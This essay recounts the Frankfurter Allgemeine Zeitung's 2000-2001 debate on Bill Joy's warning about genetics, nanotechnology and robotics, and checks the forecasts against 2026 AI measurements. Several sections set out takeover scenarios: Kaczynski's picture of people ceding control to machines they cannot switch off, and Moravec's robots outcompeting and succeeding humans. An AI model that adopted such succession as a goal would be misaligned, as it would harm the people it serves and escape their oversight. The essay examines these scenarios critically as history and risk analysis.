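# The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung debate on Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000–2001)

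## Bill Joy's warning of April 2000

The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung debate was a series of articles, beginning in the early summer of 2000, on whether robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) might end the human species. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ) is a conservative German national daily run by a group of publishers. One of them, Frank Schirrmacher, announced the series on 23 May in *Wake-Up Call for Europe Tech* (2000). It ran in the feuilleton, the arts and ideas section, where, according to Standpoint's essay *Kultur Shock*, Germany holds its liveliest debates and readers expect arguments about assisted suicide or immigration as well as reviews. The central text was an essay by the American software engineer Bill Joy, which the FAZ printed in German in early June. In *Schlecht geträumt?*, a commentary on the debate, the sociologist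 Jost Halfmann contrasts Joy with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and also quotes Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Beyond 2001* (2000), Schirrmacher discussed a reply to Joy by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. He later edited a paperback of texts from the series, *Die Darwin AG* (2001), or "Darwin Inc."

Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay of roughly 12,000 words, appeared in the April issue of the American technology magazine Wired. It drew attention largely because of its author. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. As a graduate student he had put together the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and he had since worked on the Java programming language and three microprocessor designs. Markoff (2000) noted in the New York Times that such warnings had until then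 come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy insisted that he was no Luddite. Fortune's issue of 6 March had carried a cheerful cover article by him on the computer industry, and he told Markoff that the two pieces covered different time spans.

### Machines that displace people

Joy dates his unease to the autumn of 1998. After a technology conference, he was sitting in a hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument he and Searle had begun on stage. Kurzweil held that technology would improve faster and faster, and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy never returns to this objection, and he doesn't need to, because a machine can displace people whether or not it is conscious. He was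 shaken to hear from an inventor he respected that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility.

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy was especially troubled by a passage describing two possible outcomes if computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. In the first, the machines make their own decisions. People let them decide more and more because the results are better, though nobody hands over power and no machine seizes it. Eventually society is so complicated that no human could run it, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a small elite keeps control, and most people are useless to it because nobody needs their work. The elite may kill them, reduce the birth rate until they die out, or keep them fed and occupied like domestic animals.

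A reader of Kurzweil's book learns only on turning the page that the passage was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy calls the bombings criminally insane but does not think that this answers the passage. He reads it as a case of unintended consequences and adds the examples of antibiotics, whose overuse bred resistant bacteria, and DDT, which bred resistant mosquitoes. These examples are good evidence that meddling with complex systems has unexpected results, but weaker evidence for the particular slide into dependence that Kaczynski describes, which Joy adopts largely unchanged.

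Joy takes an economic version of the same fear from the roboticist Hans Moravec. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern placental mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, though their metabolisms and nervous systems were only slightly better. Moravec argued that robot industries would do the same to people in a completely free market, bidding against one another for matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, "perhaps for a long while", by taxing the robots' output to support people. Joy quotes this concession but gives more weight to Moravec's expectation that robots will succeed us in the end. When Joy took these passages to Danny Hillis, the supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted most, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people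 would get used to them, which did not reassure Joy.

What gave these pictures a date was computing power. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Joy had expected the trend to last only until about 2010, when chips would begin to reach physical limits. Then in 1999 he learned of progress in molecular electronics, where single molecules do the work of transistors, and he gave the trend another thirty years. By 2030, he wrote, engineers would probably be making machines "a million times as powerful as the personal computers of today". A million is close to 2^20, so his figure needs twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months. At the two-year pace the gain would be 2^15, about 33,000. Joy does not say which pace he used. (Halfmann's summary moves the date to about 2020; the Wired text has 2030.)

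Up to this point Joy argues from his own field. For the next step, from fast machines to intelligent ones, he relies on other people's ideas, writing that so much computing power would be "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec". He does not explain how anyone would write the software, although in his own work he had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, and computers' ability to think had always seemed to him "clearly absent". He also asserts, without explaining why, that going from the first intelligent robot to a whole species of them, making improved copies of themselves, would take "only a small step".

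Joy's own contribution to the AI argument drew on his experience with unreliable software. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, with modest success. He believed that people overestimate their ability to design things, and thought it likely that a future built on far more powerful systems would also fail to go to plan. He was similarly sceptical of Kurzweil's hope of near immortality by copying minds into machines, doubting that the result would still be human. These are reasons to expect trouble from intelligent machines if they arrive, but not evidence about whether they will arrive by 2030.

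### Self-replication and grey goo

Joy fears nanotechnology for a different reason, which is that its devices could be dangerous just by copying themselves, even if they could not think. The machines Kaczynski and Moravec describe displace people by being cleverer or cheaper, and ordinary factories could build them one at a time.

The idea of "assemblers" came from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described molecular machines that would put atoms together into almost any product, including more assemblers. Joy had read the book in the 1980s and enjoyed it. At a nanotechnology conference in 1989, he said that researchers could not simply do their science and ignore the ethics. Physicists then convinced him that the technology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that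 molecular electronics had become practical. Joy reread Drexler, was dismayed at how little he had remembered of the long section on dangers, and concluded that assemblers were quite likely to be developed within twenty years.

Joy's move from circuits with single-molecule switches to assemblers, machines that build other machines, is probably the least supported step in the essay. He argues that molecular electronics would become enormously lucrative within the decade and that the profits would draw investment into all kinds of nanotechnology. He leaves it to Drexler to explain whether and how an assembler could work.

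Drexler had also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might outcompete real ones, spread on the wind like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Specialists called this the grey goo problem. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, describes it more exactly as a scenario in which nanorobots that can copy themselves and survive unaided in nature turn living matter across the whole globe into more nanorobots.

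The speed in such scenarios comes from doubling. Joy gives no figures, but Drexler worked an example in his book. Take one machine that needs 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself. After 1,000 seconds there are two, after 2,000 seconds four, and so on, because every copy starts copying as well. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which makes 36 doublings:

2^36 = 68,719,476,736, or about 69 billion machines.

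If each replicator weighed as much as a bacterium, roughly a trillionth of a gram, together they would still weigh less than a tenth of a gram. Ten hours later they would weigh some 4,700 tonnes. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every machine, including the last one built, finds all the material and energy it needs without slowing down. Bacteria in a flask double at a comparable pace for a few hours and then run out of food. The danger therefore depends on how well a replicator could obtain material and energy in the open environment.

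Joy adds to Drexler's picture that a simple laboratory accident could start the process, and that an attacker would not have to be suicidal, because someone could design the devices to affect only one region or only people with certain genes. He also cites the biologist Stuart Kauffman on a peptide, a chain of 32 amino acids, that helps make copies of itself. The peptide is much simpler than a device that could consume forests, but Joy takes it as a hint that self-replication may be more common in nature, and harder to control, than people had thought.

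Genetic engineers don't have to invent a replicator, because viruses and bacteria already copy themselves. Among other things, Joy worries that people might re-engineer themselves into separate and unequal species and so destroy the basis of democracy. His main fear is a "White Plague", a name he takes from a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, mad with grief after the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. This danger relies least on Kurzweil, Moravec or Drexler, though Joy gives it less space than the others in his essay.

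### Why the old controls would not hold

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (including artificial intelligence) under the initials GNR and contrasted them with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. A country that wanted a nuclear bomb needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical programmes also tended to need large installations. Joy thought GNR would require neither rare materials nor large installations, so individuals and small groups could for the first time cause destruction on that scale: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called this knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He thought time was short because people can copy ideas freely, without having to mine or refine anything.

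The older weapons also differed in that governments had developed most of them in their own laboratories, mainly for military use. Companies were developing GNR for products that people wanted, and as Joy observes, there is no profit in publicising the dangers. The new technologies could also copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, "but one bot can become many". Joy was familiar with copying from his work on computer networks, where at worst it brings down a machine or a network, but in the new technologies it would do physical damage.

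The contrast does not fit all three technologies equally well. Small groups with the right knowledge are a plausible worry in genetics but play no part in Moravec's story, in which whole industries of robots outbid humanity. Contagious biological weapons could already replicate in the twentieth century, so replication separates GNR from nuclear and chemical weapons more clearly than from biological ones.

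### The bomb, the shields and relinquishment

Joy uses the Manhattan Project as his model of how clever people lose control of an invention. The physicists began work on the atomic bomb because Hitler might get one first. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them felt the effort should perhaps stop. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, argued for going on because the United Nations, soon to be formed, ought to know about atomic weapons. Joy finds this reason odd and suspects the project continued out of momentum, since the first test was close. The physicists went ahead with that test even though an early calculation by Edward Teller had suggested that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. A plan to place nuclear work under an international agency came before the United Nations in 1946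 and failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb three years later.

The lesson is mostly about timing. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957, which Joy thinks was about 15 years too late. He wanted the discussion of GNR to come before the breakthrough, and he warned that the last step to "wild self-replication" might be small and sudden, unlike the huge final effort at Los Alamos. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, reports that Joy meant his essay to recall Einstein's 1939 letter telling President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible. The letter is a strange model for a plea to hold back, because it helped to start the American bomb programme.

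Joy gives no estimate of his own of the risk of human extinction. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put it at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through". The essay does not explain how either man arrived at his estimate.

Joy then considers moving into space, but this would leave most people behind, and the colonists would probably take the same technologies with them. Drexler had proposed a defensive shield of nanorobots that would hunt down dangerous replicators, like an immune system for the biosphere. Joy answers that it might develop the equivalent of an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere itself. He also recalls the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned shield against Soviet missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had dismissed the idea of such a national umbrella as nonsense. The autoimmune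 objection is a real argument against Drexler's shield, but for genetics and robotics Joy only states that "similar difficulties" apply. This is far from obvious for disease, since vaccines and quarantine are shields of a sort and do not attack the biosphere.

The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for "certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave up developing them unilaterally and without conditions because they were hard to create but easy to copy, so an American programme would eventually have armed rogue states and terrorists. International conventions against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. Joy thought the same reasoning applied to genetics, nanotechnology and robotics.

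Joy acknowledges that enforcing relinquishment would require inspections of companies as well as government laboratories, and of computer networks as well as buildings. Firms would need new protection for their intellectual property before admitting inspectors. People would lose some privacy and freedom of action, and would resist. Scientists and engineers would have to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and blow the whistle on colleagues, even when doing so would harm them personally. Joy wants a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale", but the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system to scale up. He also says that verification gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles the permitted work, and that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) do not divide clearly into military and commercial uses.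 By his reasoning, a ban on GNR work would be very hard to verify. He told Markoff that he doubted anyone could restrain the commercial world.

Joy's proposal is vaguest on AI. A ban on replicators that can live in the open would have a clear target, but Joy names no line of research to stop in the case of machines that people come to depend on because they give better answers. He says only that he would be obliged to give up his own work on reliable software if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, and that he can now imagine such a day.

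American newspapers and broadcasters took up the essay at once. *Sun Rises Over Aspen's Bill Joy* lists Joy's appearances between 13 and 17 March on CNN, National Public Radio, Good Morning America and other programmes. His own industry was less receptive. In *Valley to Bill Joy*, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle told Chaudhry (2000) that relinquishment was impossible, and foolish if other countries might go ahead, while Moravec said that turning into robots was both inevitable and desirable. Joy said that "ordinary people seem more able to get the point."

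## How the newspaper took up the subject, May to July 2000

The FAZ came to Joy through its coverage of genetics. In April 2000 Craig Venter's company Celera Genomics, which was racing the international Human Genome Project to sequence all human DNA, announced that it had finished reading the DNA and only had to put the pieces in order. On 18 April the FAZ published a long interview with Venter, *Dies ist ein Handelskrieg* ("This is a trade war"; Venter, Schirrmacher and Müller-Jung 2000), in which he said that others were abusing gene patents and his company was not. The same day it published a portrait of Venter, *Die Patente der Fliege* ("The patents of the fly"; Schirrmacher 2000).

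Schirrmacher, then 40, was a literary scholar who had run the arts pages from 1989 and become one of the newspaper's publishers in 1994. In 1998 and 1999 he orchestrated a national quarrel about the memory of the Holocaust between the novelist Martin Walser and Ignatz Bubis, the head of Germany's Central Council of Jews. The publisher Burda wrote in a 2014 obituary, *Farewell to my friend Frank Schirrmacher*, that he took a long walk with Schirrmacher on the island of Rügen in July 2000 and found him dramatically changed, fascinated by the revolution in science and technology. They talked a good deal about Venter.

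### The manifesto of 23 May

Schirrmacher announced the series in a polemic datelined New York. *Von Habermas zu Schirrmacher* (Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, 2014) gives the polemic's German headline as "Die Nachschulung. Europa schläft" (roughly, "Retraining. Europe is asleep"). Schirrmacher first complained that technical surprises now came almost every week and that "Europe has nothing to say about it". Venter was decoding the genome, he wrote, and the public treated this as a matter for the patent office. He complained that people discussed their dependence on data networks only when the "love bug", an e-mail virus, shut systems down for a day.

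Schirrmacher blamed the way Europeans had first encountered the computer. They had experienced it as a "retraining program", from typewriter to computer and from computer to Internet, and he pictured the typical intellectual fumbling irritably with a new word processor. He argued that people who learn about computers this way will class them with the car and the refrigerator, as one more appliance to get used to. He was certain that this was a mistake but did little to prove it. He cited Kurzweil's forecast that biotechnology, nanotechnology and computing would change life more in twenty years than the whole twentieth century had, admitted that Kurzweil might be wrong, and called the forecast "definitely worth talking about".

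Schirrmacher wrote that hardly anyone in Germany knew Kurzweil's name, though German translations of such books were in the shops. *Das Evangelium des robo sapiens* (Brödner 2001), a review of popular works on artificial intelligence, lists German editions of Kurzweil and Moravec from 1999 and of a book co-written by Drexler from 1994. Schirrmacher knew of the Kurzweil translation and partly blamed Kurzweil's obscurity on its title, "Homo S@piens", which he thought could pass for a parody. His complaint was about who was reading such books, but his only evidence was the man with the word processor, and he named no European intellectual who fits that picture.

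Most of the article consists of encounters with Americans. Jaron Lanier, who had invented the term "virtual reality", told Schirrmacher that "Europe has stopped thinking" but had "supplied the software". Lanier expected computers to start asking the old philosophical questions about being and consciousness soon, and then they could use what Kant and Heidegger had written. He was at least half joking, since he also thought that philosophers had been testing buggy software on humankind for centuries. Schirrmacher took the metaphor seriously enough to end the article with it, writing that "We should be helping write the code for tomorrow."

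Nathan Myhrvold, who had become a billionaire as Microsoft's research strategist, provided the numbers. Computers had become a million times faster since 1970, he said, and he expected the same speed of improvement for another twenty years. Schirrmacher explained that a factor of a million is the difference between a year and 30 seconds, which is right. He went on to say that by 2010 a computer would need 30 seconds for a task that would have taken a 1970s machine a million years. That would take a second factor of a million in only ten years, when the first had taken thirty. At a constant pace, a millionfold gain in thirty years is a hundredfold gain in ten, so the total by 2010 would be 10^8:

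30 seconds × 10^8 = 3 × 10^9 seconds, or about 95 years.

So the 1970s machine would have needed about a century. The second million would arrive around 2030, the same date that Joy had given. (There is another slip in the English version, which puts the number of ways to arrange 59 objects at 10^20 and compares it to the number of protons and neutrons in the universe. The correct figure is about 10^80, so this may just be a misprint.)

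Schirrmacher also describes Myhrvold in the lobby of the Waldorf-Astoria on 19 May, giving 30-year-old Ben Goertzel fifteen minutes to present the artificial intelligence he was trying to build for the Internet. Myhrvold asked whether the AI knew what it was. "It's still a baby," Goertzel said. Schirrmacher compares the scene with Goethe receiving the young Heine, and with the Paris cafés where visitors once went to see Sartre. These comparisons explain better than the forecasts why he wanted such people in an arts section, because they show that he saw them as holding the place writers and philosophers used to have.

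Danny Hillis, the computer designer whose calm had failed to reassure Joy, told Schirrmacher that in a few decades everyday places such as schools, libraries, government offices and doctors' surgeries would no longer be as people knew them. Hillis was also building a mechanical clock to run for 10,000 years, and Schirrmacher remarks that it might still be ticking "in a world without humans". This is the closest he comes to Joy's subject. The manifesto does not mention Joy, and in it Schirrmacher worries that Europe will be left behind.

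### Brockman and the third culture

Schirrmacher promised articles over the coming months by the theoreticians of the "third culture", a term he took from John Brockman, a New York literary agent who also published Edge, a website and mailing list for scientists' essays. Edge's *The Victory of the Third Culture (Der Sieg der dritten Kultur)* (2000), the English version of a German press article of 31 July, traces the term to the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow, who argued in 1959 that Western culture had split into two camps, the sciences and the humanities, which could no longer talk to each other. Snow hoped for a third culture in which people with a humanist education would explain the work of physicists and biologists in ordinary language. In Brockman's version, scientists tell the public directly "who and what we are".

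Many of them were also his clients. Brockman represented more than 150 scientists, including Richard Dawkins and Steven Pinker, and had sold one astrophysicist's book for two million dollars. He also represented Rupert Sheldrake, who believed that dogs were clairvoyant, so being Brockman's client did not guarantee sound science. The German article is friendly to the third culture but points out that American researchers compete for grants and have learned to put on a show. It dismisses Kurzweil's timetable for conscious machines as showing more love for his computer than understanding of the human mind.

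Edge published the manifesto in English in July. In his introduction, Brockman wrote that Schirrmacher meant to change the FAZ's culture and hoped that Germany, and Europe with it, would start to change too. He added that in a few weeks Schirrmacher had brought the ideas of Joy, Kurzweil, Venter, the geneticist James Watson, the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran and others to the forefront of German discussion. Brockman had an obvious interest in saying so, but the German article also singles out the FAZ for its attention to such subjects.

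The newspaper and Edge had also begun to work together. The first result was "The Second Coming", a manifesto by David Gelernter, the computer scientist whom the Unabomber had injured. It came out in English and German at the same time, shortly before Brockman wrote his introduction, and so reached German readers much faster than Kurzweil's book had.

### Joy in German

On 6 June, two weeks after the manifesto, the FAZ printed Joy's essay as "Warum die Zukunft uns nicht braucht", a literal translation of the English title. Brödner describes the text as a slightly shortened translation but doesn't list the cuts. It was still very long for a daily newspaper. *Avantgarde spielen* (Hermes 2000), an attack on the campaign in the weekly Jungle World, calls it a voluminous reprint.

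Schirrmacher introduced the essay on the front page, treating it as important news although it was already two months old in English. According to Hermes, he played Cassandra there, as Joy had, but was really "höchst fasziniert" (highly fascinated). The claim that he was fascinated is an opponent's guess at his motives, though it fits the manifesto well enough.

Brödner quotes Joy's proposal in a German translation that is a little more absolute than the English. Joy wanted "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. In the German, he demands that we give up developing all too dangerous technologies and set limits to the search for certain forms of knowledge. The restriction on knowledge, which in English is the means of limiting the technologies, becomes a second demand. The FAZ translated "relinquishment" as "Verzicht",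 an everyday word for going without something. Brödner himself calls the proposal a moratorium, which suggests a pause, though Joy's sentence has no end date in either language.

Joy's plea to stop research probably suited Schirrmacher, even though the newspaper had just told Europeans to catch up, because Joy accepted most of Kurzweil's forecast and was afraid of it. In the manifesto, Schirrmacher had asked only that people take the forecast seriously enough to argue about it, and a frightened insider was at least as useful for that as an enthusiast.

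### Six pages of letters

The campaign's best-known act came three weeks later, when the FAZ filled six pages with the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical building blocks of DNA. The pages ran the day after the official genome announcement at the White House, where Craig Venter appeared with his rival Francis Collins. PLOS's *Memories of Craig Venter* (2026) dates the announcement to 26 June 2000. Burda recalls the FAZ's headline as "Craig Venter's last words". The letters were in groups of six, like words, and a note explained that Venter had sent the data at three o'clock the previous morning and that they contained the last sequence his company had decoded. If the note ran with the letters, the file reached Frankfurt some hours before the ceremony in Washington.

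Hermes, who quotes the note, dates the six pages to 27 July. This must be a slip for June, since Burda and the media researcher Schäfer, in *Humangenomforschung in der Mediendebatte*, both give 27 June. The geneticist Lehrach's article on the decoding of the genome, *Wichtiger als die Mondlandung* ("More important than the moon landing", 2000), also appeared in the FAZ of 27 June.

Readers could learn nothing from the letters themselves. Even at 100,000 letters a page, six pages would hold only 600,000 of the genome's roughly three billion, or one in five thousand. "Last words" was also premature, because Venter and Collins presented only a working draft that June. As Schäfer points out, researchers announced the sequencing of the genome again in 2001 and once more after that. As a gesture, though, printing the letters did what the manifesto had asked for. Schirrmacher had complained in May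 that the public treated Venter's work as a case for the patent office, and he printed it where readers expected literature.

### New subjects for the arts pages

The classical feuilleton reviewed theatre, music and books for readers with a humanist education. Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik credits Schirrmacher with breaking that tradition almost single-handedly. Hermes noticed at the time that articles he would have expected under "Technology and Motoring", "Nature and Science" or business had been moving to the culture pages for weeks. Interviews, which the FAZ's feuilleton had hardly ever used, now ran at extraordinary length. According to Edge's German article, the arts pages now covered the fruit fly, the elections to the body that runs Internet addresses and the poor support for German research.

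Schäfer studied about 400 articles on the genome in the FAZ, the Süddeutsche Zeitung and Die Welt. The FAZ printed 200 articles on the subject in 2000 alone, more than any other German newspaper, and led the way in moving the genome from the science section to the feuilleton and interpreting it in cultural terms. The move did little to change who was speaking. Across the three newspapers, genome researchers and scientists from neighbouring fields made up half of the non-journalist speakers. Churches, campaign groups and social movements together accounted for one in twenty, and Venter alone appeared almost twice as often as all of them combined. Schäfer does not separate the FAZ's arts pages from the rest, so they may have been more varied. Schirrmacher had said he wanted Europeans to join in, but on the genome, at least, the debate was mostly scientists explaining their own work.

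### Comments on Edge

Brockman sent the manifesto to his contributors and published seven replies with it on 10 July. Stewart Brand, the founder of the Whole Earth Catalog, called the manifesto "an endearingly almost random sample of ideas and thinkers". He thought Germany was more alert than most countries because publishers there had translated his book about Hillis's clock and two German video teams were filming the clock's development.

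Two replies came from Germans in the software business. Sebastian Schnitzenbaumer, who ran a company in Munich, found Schirrmacher's picture biased because it left out Germany's new entrepreneurs. He blamed the generation of 1968, which had worked its way into the bureaucracy and now, he said, distrusted any optimism about the future. His own firm had just signed a contract to put Bavaria's government forms online. Kai Krause, a graphics software designer who had returned to the Rhine after 25 years, mostly in California, welcomed the attack on "old encrusted layers" but objected to Lanier's line about Europe. He wrote that several hundred million people had not stopped thinking, though perhaps they should talk about it more. He also doubted that America was as advanced as Schirrmacher made it look, because the gap between people like Hillis and ordinary Americans was huge.

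Joy's essay had been out in German for a month by then, and none of the seven mentioned it. The psychologist David Myers came closest to a warning when he suggested that the FAZ might look into whether the Internet makes people lonely and depressed.

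## The replies of summer 2000

Kurzweil, whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, agreed that self-replicating machines would be dangerous but thought people would cope. In a text that Halfmann quotes from *Die Darwin AG*, he compares nanorobots with computer viruses, which had done damage but had also helped build up the "immune defence" of computer networks. He expected humanity to master nanotechnology too, although it was far more dangerous. Halfmann gives no newspaper date for this text or the one by Brooks, so it is uncertain when the FAZ printed them.

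The comparison with computer networks is not very reassuring, and Joy had already drawn the opposite lesson from them. When a virus gets into an office network, someone can unplug the machines, wipe them and restore the files from a backup, but there is no backup for a forest. Network defences also tend to improve after an attack has succeeded.

### Faster chips and unreliable software

Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he called the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, which Edge published the following March, explains that the pace of technical change itself doubles every ten years, and that the twenty-first century will therefore bring 20,000 years of progress at the current pace. He doesn't show the calculation, but the figure comes out if each decade runs at the speed it reaches at its end:

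10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

If the pace rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years. The difference matters much less than the assumption that the doubling will go on for a century.

Kurzweil had better evidence for computers. Moore's law describes integrated circuits, the fifth kind of computing machinery after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each kind improved slowly, then very fast, and then levelled off, by which time engineers had moved on to the next. He expected three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips when those reached their limits.

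Jaron Lanier, the virtual-reality pioneer whom Schirrmacher had quoted in his manifesto, thought such forecasts left out the software. His essay "One Half of a Manifesto", published on Edge in September 2000, attacked a creed he called "cybernetic totalism". A partial reprint, *Excerpts from "One Half of a Manifesto"* (Lanier 2001), credits only Edge, and it is not clear that the FAZ printed the essay. The creed's followers believe that people are nothing more than patterns of information, that something like Darwin's theory explains all culture, and that Moore's law will make computers better as well as faster. They also believe that computers will soon overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020. Lanier wrote that many of his friends and colleagues held some version of this last belief.

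Lanier's practical objection doesn't depend on his philosophy. He wrote that the prophets "have confused ideal computers with real computers". Real computers break for reasons that people can't always find, and they are hard to improve because new programs have to work with old ones. Lanier concluded from this experience that powerful machines would not arrive on schedule, while Joy had concluded from the same experience that they would go wrong.

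Kurzweil (2001) answered on Edge the following July in *One Half of an Argument*. He first corrected the date, saying that a thousand dollars would buy hardware equal to a human brain by 2020 but that the software would take until around 2030. He then accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism" and gave the genome as an example. In 1985 biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it, so the goal of finishing in 15 years looked absurd to them. At a constant pace the job would have taken 10,000 years, but if the pace doubles every year it takes about 14. The example is a good answer to people who extend today's pace in a straight line, but a weaker parallel to artificial intelligence, because the biochemists already knew how to read DNA and only had to do it faster.

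Kurzweil conceded more about software than he seems to have noticed. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every year. Over thirty years that makes programmers 32 times as productive and computers about a billion times as powerful for the same money, which is roughly the gap Lanier was complaining about. Kurzweil proposed to close it by copying the brain instead of writing out intelligence line by line. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already built working models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, and Kurzweil thought that detailed models of all the several hundred regions would follow within thirty years. He added that neural networks and other self-organising methods can produce complicated behaviour that their designers did not write in.

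### Robots as successors

Moravec expected a new generation of all-purpose robots every ten years. The first, in 2010, would be at the level of a lizard, able to interpret complicated three-dimensional images and understand simple speech. By 2040 robots would reach human level. They would simulate the world, think about their own simulations, design new programs and develop consciousness. Brödner summarises this timetable from the German edition of Moravec's book, and it is not clear that Moravec wrote anything for the FAZ himself.

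After that, the robots would run fully automated factories and build their own descendants. People would live in idle wealth, which Moravec compared to conditions in Switzerland, while the robots colonised space. Moravec did not mind the prospect of robots succeeding humans, which frightened Joy.

Brooks, the MIT roboticist, thought that the dependence Joy feared already existed. In the passage Halfmann quotes from the book, Brooks says that people take advice from artificial intelligence systems, read reports the systems have translated, use them to search the Internet, and have their credit applications checked by them. He also predicted that people would gradually turn into machines. If he was right, there might be no separate robot species to compete with, though Joy doubted that the merged beings would still be human. The Kaczynski passage that troubled Joy describes a society that can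 no longer choose to do without its machines. Brooks's examples show that people use these systems a great deal, but a bank that checked credit by computer in 2000 could still go back to doing it by hand.

### The forecasts in 2026

Progress in AI has been much closer to Kurzweil's expectations than to Lanier's. The research organisation METR measures it by the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for the best public models. Lanier expected software to hold everything back, but on these tasks it has not. Kurzweil was right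 about self-organising methods, since the models are neural networks that learn from data, though their builders did not have to map the brain region by region first.

Lanier's complaint about reliability has held up better. With a time horizon of 27 hours, the model still fails half of the tasks of that length. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kurzweil expected the software around 2030, and METR's results make that date look plausible but do not confirm it.

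Moravec seems to have had the order wrong. He placed program design late in his sequence, in 2040, but AI models already do a great deal of it in 2026. METR's tasks provide little evidence of how well robots see and move, so they don't test the earlier stages of his forecast. Joy's date for nanotechnology has fared worst. He expected assemblers within twenty years, but that time has passed and nobody has built one.

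### How fast could grey goo spread?

Freitas, who worked for the nanotechnology company Zyvex in Texas, addressed Joy's fear of nanorobots that consume plants and animals. He finished *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* in April 2000, two months before the FAZ printed Joy's essay. He accepted that someone might one day build such nanorobots, but thought they were highly unlikely to arise purely by accident, because a machine that can digest every kind of living matter is very hard to design. This contradicts Joy's claim that a simple laboratory accident could produce them.

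Freitas begins with a replicator that meets no obstacles. The smallest workable one might have about 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. The descendants of a single machine would then convert all life on Earth in about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. In practice they would also have to spread around the globe, which would take about a month if the wind carried them from one starting point. An attacker who released them at a million places could cut this to 40 minutes.

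They would also need materials and energy. Living matter is the obvious target because it provides carbon and fuel, whereas ordinary rock contains very little usable energy. Some elements would be scarce. Existing designs need far more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

Heat is the most important limit. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of nanorobots releases about 100 megajoules, so the faster the machines work, the hotter their surroundings get. Once they give off as much heat as the environment can take, they cannot speed up, so each doubling of their numbers takes twice as long as the one before. If they did the last doubling in about 12 days, the Earth's average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water. To keep the warming down to about 4°C, roughly what Freitas thought climatologists would detect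 at once, they would need about 20 months.

That figure is low, because Freitas's table gives 5 × 10^7 seconds, or 19 months, for the last doubling alone. Each earlier doubling takes half as long as the one after it, so the whole heat-limited phase lasts about twice as long as the final doubling, or more than three years. The warning would also come early. In another of his examples, which allows an average temperature of 27°C, the machines reach the heat limit when they amount to only 0.001 per cent of the living matter on Earth, and they still need seven months to finish.

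All this depends on the 100-megajoule figure. Drexler had argued that a thousandth of that might be possible in theory, in which case the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling anything. Freitas answers that nobody knows how to design such a machine, which was true in 2000 but doesn't rule out a later design.

A slower swarm would be harder to detect by its heat. Freitas estimates that plants grow back fast enough to replace between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter a year. Suppose a swarm consumes 10 per cent, about 5 × 10^14 kilograms. With his own figure for waste heat:

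5 × 10^14 kg × 10^8 J/kg = 5 × 10^22 joules a year, or about 1.6 × 10^15 watts.

This is less than 1 per cent of the sunlight that warms the Earth's surface, and in his model it would raise the temperature by only about 0.6°C. But the swarm would need around a decade, and people would notice the forests disappearing.

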